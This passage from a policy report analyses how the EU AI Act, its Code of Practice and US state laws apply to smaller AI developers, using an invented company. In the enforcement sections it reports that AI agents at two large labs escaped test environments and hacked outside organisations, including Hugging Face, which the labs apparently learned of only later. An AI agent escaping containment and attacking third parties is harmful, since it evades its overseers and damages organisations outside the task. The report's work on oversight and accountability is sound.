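These duties don't require Larkfield to run any dangerous-capability evaluations. The technical documentation must describe how the company tested the model and what it found, but the Act doesn't prescribe tests for biology or cyberattacks at this level. Larkfield doesn't have to publish that documentation, since the training summary is the only one of the four duties that requires a public document.

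The EU's Code of Practice turns the Article 53 duties into more specific tasks for the companies that sign it. Its Transparency chapter includes a standard form showing which details are for the AI Office and which are for companies building on the model. Signatories keep old versions of the completed form for ten years and normally answer those companies' requests for information within 14 days. Under the Copyright chapter, signatories don't bypass paywalls when they collect training data from the web. They follow robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors may copy from a website, and avoid sites that EU courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers. They take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and name a contact for complaints.

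For a small company, most of this is record-keeping. If engineers log data sources, processor-hours and test results during training, filling in the form should take days or weeks, but without those records the company may be unable to reconstruct the information. Respecting copyright owners' refusals is harder, because it affects which data the company can use, and the company can't easily remove a work from a finished model.

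The Act expressly allows a developer below the systemic-risk threshold to sign up voluntarily for the Code's safety commitments. Doing so would give outsiders better evidence of its intentions than complying with Article 53, which covers almost none of the subjects in a safety framework.

### The open-source exemption

Developers of genuinely open models do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about that data.

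To qualify, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The licence can require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It can also restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.

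A developer loses the open-source exemption if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, requires a separate licence for businesses or for products with many users, or makes money from access to the model. Making money from access includes charging for downloads, offering the model only on the developer's own website with advertisements, requiring users to buy support, and collecting their personal data for anything beyond security. Optional paid support and premium versions do not affect the exemption. Whether Cohere's Command A+ qualifies depends on its licence and how Cohere makes money from it, not on the open-source label.

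The exemption for open models doesn't cover those with systemic risk. Lawmakers granted it partly because open models support research and competition, and partly because publishing the weights and instructions already gives people much of what the required documents would contain. Neither reason makes a dangerous model safer, and exempting systemic-risk models would excuse their developers from safety work where mistakes are hardest to correct.

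Open-weight developers have a strong reason to stay below 10^25 FLOP, because a company that exceeds that threshold loses the exemption and takes on the safety duties at the same time.

### The dates, and what changed in 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to every model that reached the EU market after that date. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They don't have to retrain these models or make them unlearn data if that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify the gaps. Because the Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model, a company still updating a model from before August 2025 appears to keep the 2027 deadline. A new main training run produces a new model,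 for which the developer must comply from its release.

The Commission couldn't enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The EU's amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, simplified the AI Act and postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change the articles that set the compute threshold, the duties of model developers or the deadline for older models. Small developers who saw news of the delay may wrongly think it covers these articles too.

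Most of its relief for SMEs and small mid-caps also concerns AI systems. Both groups can use a simplified form for the technical documentation of a high-risk system, and small mid-caps now have a lower maximum for some fines. Neither change applies to general-purpose models, because separate articles cover their documentation and fines. If Larkfield sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, it could use the simplified form for the tool but would still have to provide the standard documents for the model.

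A recital in the original Act calls for simplified ways for SMEs to comply with the model duties. Recitals help courts and officials interpret a law, but they don't create exemptions, and this one doesn't mention small mid-caps. A small company can reasonably expect the AI Office to accept shorter documents, but not to waive them entirely.

The amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal act that would have given it general validity throughout the EU. The Commission now only assesses whether the Code is adequate and publishes the result. It can therefore no longer use that power to impose the Code on small developers that didn't sign it.

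### Whether compute is a good stand-in for risk

Compute has practical advantages as a legal test. A company can estimate it before training, using figures it already needs to rent processors, and without hiring experts in fields such as biology. A developer that has spent about $22 million on computing for one model can probably afford to test it. But the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and it is a weaker proxy for danger.

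Efficient training is the biggest problem with the compute threshold. With the fifty-fold saving that Magic reported, a company could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP by using 2 × 10^23, just above the threshold for general-purpose models. It would then have no duty to assess severe risks unless the Commission designated the model. Distillation creates a similar problem, because a smaller model can gain abilities from a larger one whose training compute doesn't count towards the smaller model's total. Training compute also doesn't reflect how long a model is allowed to work on a task, which also affects what it can achieve.

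The threshold can also be too strict. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) cited an estimate that 11 companies worldwide had models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. A year later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Some of those will be ordinary models from companies that train inefficiently. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which it can do without amending the Act, but it had not committed to this. Raising the threshold would exempt some of those companies, but also some developers that train dangerous models efficiently, and lowering it would cover more of both.

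Some risky models fall outside these classes no matter how much compute was used to train them. A model that designs proteins or completes DNA sequences does a narrow range of tasks and doesn't generate language, images or video. It would probably not count as general-purpose, so its developer would have none of the duties described here, even if the model could help someone alter a virus.

The Commission's power to designate models is supposed to cover models that the compute threshold misses. It may work for a small company whose efficient model matches the most advanced ones, but it is less suited to a model that trails them and is still dangerous, because the Act compares capabilities with the most advanced models rather than with a fixed level of danger. Suppose Larkfield's next model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, could carry out serious cyberattacks but was a year behind the most advanced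 models. It would fall below the compute threshold, and the Commission would struggle to show that its capabilities were equivalent to theirs. The Commission might have to rely on the model's impact, which is hard to demonstrate before release.

Larkfield's cyberattack benchmark triggered a full evaluation at one fifth of the legal compute threshold. A smaller developer needs a capability test of that kind even when its compute estimate shows that the law doesn't require one.

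## What the Code of Practice asks of a mid-sized developer with a systemic-risk model

Article 55 of the AI Act gives the developer of a systemic-risk model four duties on top of the basic ones that every provider owes. The text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, requires the developer to:

- test the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave
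- assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

These duties fit on half a page and set no numerical deadlines. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, expands them into ten commitments over about 40 pages. A developer that signs the Code can use the chapter to show that it complies with Article 55, although following the chapter isn't conclusive proof.

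Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company, has signed the Code and grown to 300 staff and €60 million in yearly turnover, so EU law counts it as a small mid-cap. On 1 March 2027 it settles on a training run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. It plans to release the model on 1 September. These are its main deadlines:

| Deadline | What Larkfield has to do |
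|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Notify the Commission that the model will pass the compute threshold |
| 12 April 2027 | Approve its safety framework |
| 19 April 2027 | Give the AI Office the full framework, without redactions |
| 1 September 2027 | Give the AI Office a report on the model, by the time of release |
| 1 March 2028 | Update that report |
| 1 September 2028 | Review whether the framework is adequate and whether staff followed it |
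| 1 September 2037 | Keep the model's documentation until at least this date |

### Six weeks to write a framework

Under the Code, Larkfield must notify the Commission within two weeks of settling on the training run, and approve its framework within four weeks of that notification. Six weeks is little time for a company to write its first framework, so Larkfield would do better to adapt METR's example framework well before it settles on the run.

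The framework has to describe how the company assesses and reduces risk. It sets trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute, for light, mostly automated tests during development. For each risk, it defines tiers of danger based on what the model can do and outlines the safeguards each tier calls for. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company also has to estimate when its models will reach the next tier, say who is responsible for what, and explain whether governments or other outsiders have any say in its decisions.

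The frameworks that Cohere, Magic and Naver have published would fall well short of this.

A signatory can change its framework, but each new version needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. At least once a year, it has to list the times it didn't follow the framework and plan how to avoid repeating them. It must do this sooner if it has reason to think the framework has stopped working, for example after a serious incident.

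### Assessing the four specified risks

Every signatory with a systemic-risk model has to assess the same four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk covers models that make it much easier for people to carry out such attacks, or make the attacks much more harmful. It also covers accidents.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
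- Cyber offence covers help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

A signatory therefore can't set aside catastrophic risks for such a model the way Cohere's framework does. It also has to look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

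For each risk, Larkfield writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers what is already known, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", so the company doesn't need to invent a probability.

The tests are harder because they have to be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond what developers of systemic-risk models generally accept as best practice. In effect, the largest labs and leading researchers set the standard that a company of 300 has to meet. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it would. They also need suitable expertise in the risk concerned, and the Code's examples are a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. Larkfield will probably have to hire outside specialists, at least for biology and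 manipulation.

The Code allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. This helps a developer whose model is far below any danger level, because a well-run set of cheap biology questions might be enough. A small company with a capable model gets no benefit, because the allowance depends on how dangerous the model is.

### When the company must bring in outside evaluators

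Before release, Larkfield must have qualified external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. They must also be independent, meaning they don't depend on Larkfield financially or take direction from it. A fee for one set of tests probably wouldn't make a firm dependent, but a firm that earned most of its income from Larkfield might not qualify.

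The rule has two exceptions. The first is for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already passed. The second is for a company that can't find suitable outside evaluators. To use the second exception, the company must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. It can then go ahead with its own tests, but it has to treat the lack of an outside check as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A borderline result that would have been good enough with outside confirmation may therefore fall short. Larkfield also has to justify its use of the exception to the AI Office.

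A search that starts in August for a September release would hardly count as early. If the call stays open for 20 business days and the evaluators then need another 20, Larkfield must publish the call by 7 July. That leaves no time to agree a contract, so May would be more realistic.

It is unclear whether a company can use this exception on the grounds that the evaluators it found were too expensive. Larkfield would have a weak case on price, because the computing for its training run costs about $40 million at the rates assumed earlier, many times the estimated price of a basic outside audit. It could more plausibly argue that the few qualified evaluators were busy with the largest labs.

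After release, Larkfield has to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and publish its criteria for choosing them. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for responsible testing or normally delay their findings for more than 30 business days. On this point the Code goes beyond what any company in Stelling and colleagues' study had volunteered.

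### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Larkfield may develop, release or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it has to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. If the model is already on sale, the company may have to withdraw or recall it.

This is firmer than the promises to pause that several of the largest labs have weakened, because the Code doesn't make it conditional on competitors stopping too. But each company writes its own definition of acceptable risk, and a careless company could set its tiers too high. The Code makes that harder by requiring the company to justify the tiers to the AI Office and to add a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that missed some of the model's abilities, for later improvements to the model and for safeguards that people get around.

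The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough for the way the company releases the model, and it lists retraining as one attack to consider. So in practice, a developer that publishes weights has to show that the model would be acceptable with its safeguards removed.

### Protecting the weights

Larkfield next has to name the attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and a well-resourced criminal group, which the Code describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Stopping them requires security close to RAND's third level, which a small company would struggle to reach.

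An appendix lists the measures. The company keeps a register of every device that holds the model's weights and encrypts the weights in storage and in transit. It checks the backgrounds of people who could access the weights, and it reviews the list of people with access at least every six months. If it lacks the expertise to review its own security, it has outsiders do it. The company can replace a measure that doesn't suit it with another that achieves the same aim, and it can phase in the measures as the model becomes more capable.

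If Larkfield's model is less capable than the best open-weight model of September 2027, the Code exempts the company from the entire security commitment. Article 55 has no such exemption, so leaving the weights unprotected would still be unwise.

### The report on the model

Larkfield must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. In the report, Larkfield explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes the results of every relevant test, how the testers got the best performance from the model, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test. Larkfield also describes its safeguards and their limits, attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, and outlines how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

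If Larkfield isn't ready, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, until 22 September. It can do so only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report explaining why it is going ahead. The extension covers only the report, so the company must still finish its risk assessment before release.

A deliberate change to the model, such as more training, can also require a new assessment. If the change materially undermines the earlier reasons for accepting the risk, Larkfield has to finish the assessment and update its report before customers get the new version. Mistral's late training of Large 4 is the sort of change that would require this. Even without such a change, Larkfield updates the report on its most capable models every six months, unless a model hasn't changed or a better one is less than a month away.

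The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive details.

### Incidents and records

If the model may have contributed to a serious incident, Larkfield has to send the AI Office an initial report, and sometimes national authorities too. The time limit depends on the harm:

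| Incident | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 |

The reporting period starts when Larkfield learns, or has good reason to suspect, that the model was involved. Larkfield then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It can report an incident without admitting wrongdoing.

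A two-day limit includes weekends, so someone who can recognise a serious incident and knows how to report it has to be on call. The company also has to look for incidents in places such as news reports and research papers, and give customers a way to report them. This matters most for open-weight developers, who can't see how people use their models. Larkfield keeps its incident records for at least five years and its technical documentation for ten.

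### What smaller companies may skip

The Code gives SMEs and small mid-caps the same concessions, so a company with 740 staff can get as much relief as one with 20. Some of these concessions reduce a duty, while others are only invitations to ask for help.

| Subject | What an SME or small mid-cap may do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model report | Give less detail, as far as its size and capacity make this necessary | Reduces a duty |
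| Oversight | Give the job mainly to one supervisory board member instead of a committee | Reduces a duty |
| Support and monitoring | Give the job to at least one executive, apparently even one who also runs research or products | Probably reduces a duty |
| Assurance | Have the supervisory board review risk management periodically, instead of appointing an audit chief with supporting staff | Reduces a duty |
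| Outside evaluators before release | Contact the AI Office, which may offer support or resources | Help only |
| Monitoring after release, including access for evaluators | Contact the AI Office, which may offer support or resources | Help only |

For support and monitoring, the Code requires larger companies to choose an executive who isn't also responsible for research or product development. It doesn't repeat that condition for smaller companies, so the head of research could perhaps both own the risk and monitor it. Larkfield shouldn't allow this, because its board would then hear about the risk only from the person who wants to release the model.

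Larkfield's size doesn't excuse it from any report, test, deadline or security measure. The chapter's introduction says that smaller companies may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but none of the ten commitments contains such an exemption.

ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, complained that the relief for small companies in the Code's third draft was vague. The draft called for tests as rigorous as those in leading scientific journals or machine-learning conferences. According to ACT, a small company could depart from this standard only by notifying the AI Office and negotiating an alternative, and the draft gave no examples of an acceptable one. ACT feared that the results would be unpredictable and that small companies would lack the lawyers to negotiate. It asked for requirements scaled to company size, templates and checklists, and fixed timetables for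 dealing with the AI Office.

The final text only partly addressed this complaint. It replaced the comparison with journals with a definition of rigour, giving examples such as large enough samples and repeated tests. The governance concessions are specific enough for a company to use without asking anyone. But the negotiated exception for testing was removed without replacement, so small companies have a clearer standard but no way to depart from it. The Code doesn't show what a shorter model report would look like, and it sets no deadline for the AI Office to answer requests for help. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), published after the AI Act's July amendments, still lists among its complaints the lack of practical compliance tools and of any relief from the general-purpose model rules.

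### Who signed, and what refusing means

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Most of the 21 are smaller developers, including Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. Magic, Naver, G42, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai aren't on the list. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

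A signature doesn't show that a company has a systemic-risk model, because any provider of general-purpose models can sign and the list of signatories doesn't mark which of them have one. The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies. *Article 52* of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models without disclosing trade secrets.

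Among the smaller signatories, Mistral is the most likely to have a covered model. At the speed in the Commission's example, the 3,800 processors that trained Large 4 would need about two months to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the safety chapter probably covers Large 4 if its training lasted longer than that. Cohere has also signed, but that doesn't establish whether any of its models is above the threshold. For many of the others, the chapter may have no practical effect yet, unless they choose to apply it to a less powerful model, which they must then name.

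A company that refuses to sign the Code still has all the duties in Article 55. It must show by "other adequate means" that it meets them and report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the Code. A small company would therefore still have to work through the Code and then justify each difference. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

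Signing has few drawbacks for a small company that intends to comply. The company can withdraw at any time, and the Commission has to take its commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine. Refusing makes more sense for a company with a good method of its own that doesn't fit the Code, if it has the staff to explain that method.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first choice. If these dialogues aren't enough, the AI Office can demand information, get access to a model to test it, and require safeguards. It can also fine the company or make it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

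Detailed rules for tests and fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover the choice of independent experts, technical access to models, and the company's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings. Commenting on the draft rules, the law firm CMS noted that the European Commission could ask for source code, model weights and access to the systems that host the model. Under the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a company that builds a product on Larkfield's model can also start a case by filing a complaint if it thinks Larkfield has broken the rules.

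The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined only for intentional or negligent violations, which include giving misleading answers to a request for information and refusing access to a model.

The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of turnover, so for any company with a turnover below €500 million it is €15 million. That is a quarter of Larkfield's annual turnover, whereas 3 percent would be €1.8 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, only 3 percent of its turnover. Under Article 99, which covers some other fines, an SME's maximum is the lower of a percentage and a fixed sum, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya shows, but Article 101, which applies here, has no equivalent. The Commission must still keep a fine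 proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce it. Larkfield would therefore be unlikely to pay the maximum for a late report, though its investors would have to allow for the possibility.

The first known enforcement steps concern two of the largest labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. In summer 2026, AI agents at both companies got out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

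The reports don't name any smaller provider. The Commission's description of its compliance dialogues doesn't identify the developers involved, so Mistral or another mid-sized company may have taken part in one.

Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the two incidents. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market from the Act's scope, but not "testing in real world conditions". The labs could argue that their agents were in a test, and the Commission could reply that the agents reached real companies' servers. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The outcome also matters to smaller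 developers, because a company like Larkfield has to run similar cyber tests before release and has fewer people to contain an agent that escapes.

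## When a published pledge becomes legally binding outside the EU

California was the first American state to require safety frameworks from some developers by law. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires the richest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Most smaller developers have no duties under SB 53, but older laws against deceiving customers can apply to any company that makes a public promise about safety.

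### Who has duties under SB 53

Under SB 53, a developer's training compute determines whether it has any duties, and its revenue determines how many. According to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer has duties only if it has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. At the speed and price assumed earlier for the EU thresholds, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $225 million.

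The duties increase if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year.

| Duty | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
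| Not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous channel |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Pay up to $1 million for each violation | No | Yes |

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough, so the company largely writes the rules that the state enforces.

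Only the attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53, but anyone can compare a company's conduct with its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). Before SB 53, that accusation could have embarrassed OpenAI but would not have exposed it to these fines.

The lighter duties would apply to a startup that has raised enough money for a $225 million training run but doesn't yet sell much. It would face little risk of state penalties under SB 53 itself, because the section on fines applies only to large developers. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue.

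Most of the smaller developers discussed so far probably have no duties. Larkfield's largest planned run, at 1.8 × 10^25 operations, is less than a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Magic's $4 million run cost less than 2 percent of what a run at the threshold would. At the speed assumed earlier, the processors that trained Mistral Large 4 would need about 20 months to reach the threshold, so that model is probably below it too. Outsiders can't be sure about Cohere, G42 or Naver, because developers rarely publish their training compute. A G42 subsidiary that crossed the threshold couldn't avoid the heavier duties by having low sales of its own, because the whole group's revenue counts.

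### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and the state amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules and enforce them. The act's requirements could therefore become more detailed without a new vote by the legislature.

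Illinois went further on outside checks. Its governor signed a law on 6 July that makes it the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the engrossed bill, a version from before final passage (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, the fee can't depend on the result, and the developer has to publish the report with any justified redactions. Like Larkfield's outside reviewer, the auditor checks compliance, not whether the framework is strong enough. That version also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with California's 15 days.

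| Law | Takes effect | Training compute | Revenue line for the heaviest duties | Main duties above both lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | More than 10^26 | $500 million | Publish and follow a framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | More than 10^26 | $500 million | Publish and follow a framework |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | January 2027, with framework and audit from January 2028 | More than 10^26 | $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, and pay for a yearly audit |
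| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2026 | At least 10^26 | None in the definition | Manage risks and protect users |

South Korea's law has separate rules for "high-performance" and "high-impact" AI. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a system is high-performance if its cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 operations. Its operator may then need a risk management plan and measures to protect users throughout the system's life. The rules for high-impact AI depend on how people use a system. They require human oversight, a user protection plan, and records of what the operator did. The operator must also try to assess effects on fundamental rights.

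The high-impact rules probably matter more to Naver, whose 2026 framework already uses that category to decide which services need an assessment. Korean law therefore gives Naver a reason to examine its services closely but little reason, unless it trains a far larger model, to restore the capability tests it dropped.

### Attempts to override the state laws

The federal government has spent a year trying to limit state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts up to 29 November. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override some conflicting state laws. The order and the proposed statement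 are not statutes, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law.

Congress could override the state laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. But in November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws survive. The House will have a Democratic majority from January.

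SB 53 remains in force for now. Even the FRONTIER Act would preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, including laws against deception.

### A false safety claim can be illegal at any size

Under US federal law, the FTC can act against a company for a deceptive statement or omission. It has to show that the statement or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2014, for example, it settled with Snapchat, then a young company, over the claim that its messages disappeared. A safety framework is similar to a privacy policy in that the company chooses to publish it and customers may rely on it.

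A practice can also be unfair without being deceptive. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. States have similar laws. California's covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, but private claimants can sue under it only if they have lost money or property.

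In November 2026 California's attorney general used that law, along with the law on public nuisance, to sue OpenAI. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. But OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only days later, from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. No court has decided yet whether any of this was illegal. Neither law has a compute or revenue threshold, so the state could bring the same kind of case against Larkfield.

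The case also illustrates why specific statements are riskier than general ones. A court can compare a claim of "constant oversight" with logs and staff rotas. "We take safety seriously" is much safer for the company, because courts often treat such language as puffery, general praise that no reasonable customer would rely on. Many frameworks contain phrases such as "where appropriate", which have a similar effect because they let the company argue that it judged a test or safeguard inappropriate in a particular case.

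Suppose Larkfield promises to give each model five attempts at each of 40 cyber tasks before release, but gives one model three attempts at each of only 25 tasks and releases it. A regulator could prove from the company's own records that it broke the promise, but would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. That might be easy if the sales staff had shown the promise to a bank, but difficult if no customer had ever read it. Vaguer wording would protect Larkfield only partially. If it had promised only "rigorous testing", it could argue that 25 tasks were rigorous enough, but it would have no such argument if it had run no tests at all.

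### When candour becomes evidence

On 12 November 2026, days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same unfair competition law. They want to freeze AI models, according to AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

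California accuses OpenAI of misleading people about how safe its testing was. The nonprofits, by contrast, argue that the companies' warnings are true and that the companies are acting unlawfully by going ahead despite them. The court may reject this argument, and none of the defendants is a small company. But a small company's lawyer could conclude from the two cases that falsely reassuring the public creates evidence of deception and that warning the public creates evidence the company knew of the danger.

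### Why a lawyer may advise a small company to be vague

It is easier for a regulator to prove that a company broke a precise pledge than a vague one. A small company is also more likely to break a precise pledge by accident, because a single resignation can leave it without anyone to run a promised test. If the pledge brings in no customers, a lawyer who considers only legal risk will advise the company to make it vaguer or leave it out.

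Large developers face the same pressure, and it may be stronger under SB 53. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late. On a literal reading of the law, a large developer that did this today would have failed to comply with its own framework, though the fine would depend on how serious the violation was. But California requires large developers to publish something on each of the ten subjects, while Larkfield can choose to publish nothing, so the legal incentive to say nothing is strongest for the companies that the state laws exempt.

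Careful drafting removes some of the risk. Larkfield can report what it has done ("we gave this model five attempts at each of 40 tasks") instead of promising what it will always do. A true statement about the past can't become a broken promise, though a careless reader may mistake it for a promise. For the few promises it does make, the company can state the exceptions in advance and say how it will announce a lapse, such as by publishing the reason within 14 days. If it then runs fewer tests than it promised and announces this before release, it will be much harder to argue that it misled anyone.

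Legislators could also protect honest companies. SB 53 already exempts statements from its ban on misleading statements if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption doesn't excuse a large developer that fails to follow its framework, and it doesn't block a claim under consumer protection law. A broader version could shield any developer that publishes specific tests and promptly discloses any failure to run them.

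The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February and separate from the law signed in July, would have offered a bigger reward for publishing. A frontier developer would not have been liable for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. This would encourage publication, but it could leave victims of ordinary negligence without compensation. A legislature that wanted precise pledges would do better to protect companies from liability for honest lapses in testing and leave them liable for the harm their models cause.

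A contract can make a pledge binding without any new law. Larkfield could promise its business customers that they will receive the test results before each new version, and let them cancel with a refund if they don't. The customers could enforce the promise, and Larkfield would know in advance what breaking it would cost. Software companies already accept similar terms on data security, including outside audits. Contracts between AI developers and their customers are usually private, so outsiders rarely learn whether any contain such safety pledges. An agreement with investors can work the same way, as with the halt that only Larkfield's outside director could waive.

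However, a contract protects only the people who sign it. A hospital can enforce its right to see test results, but it has little reason to sue over a biology test that matters mainly to strangers, and it may give up the right for a lower price. The company should therefore publish the clause as well, although doing so brings back some of the legal exposure.

### Whether small developers should be exempt

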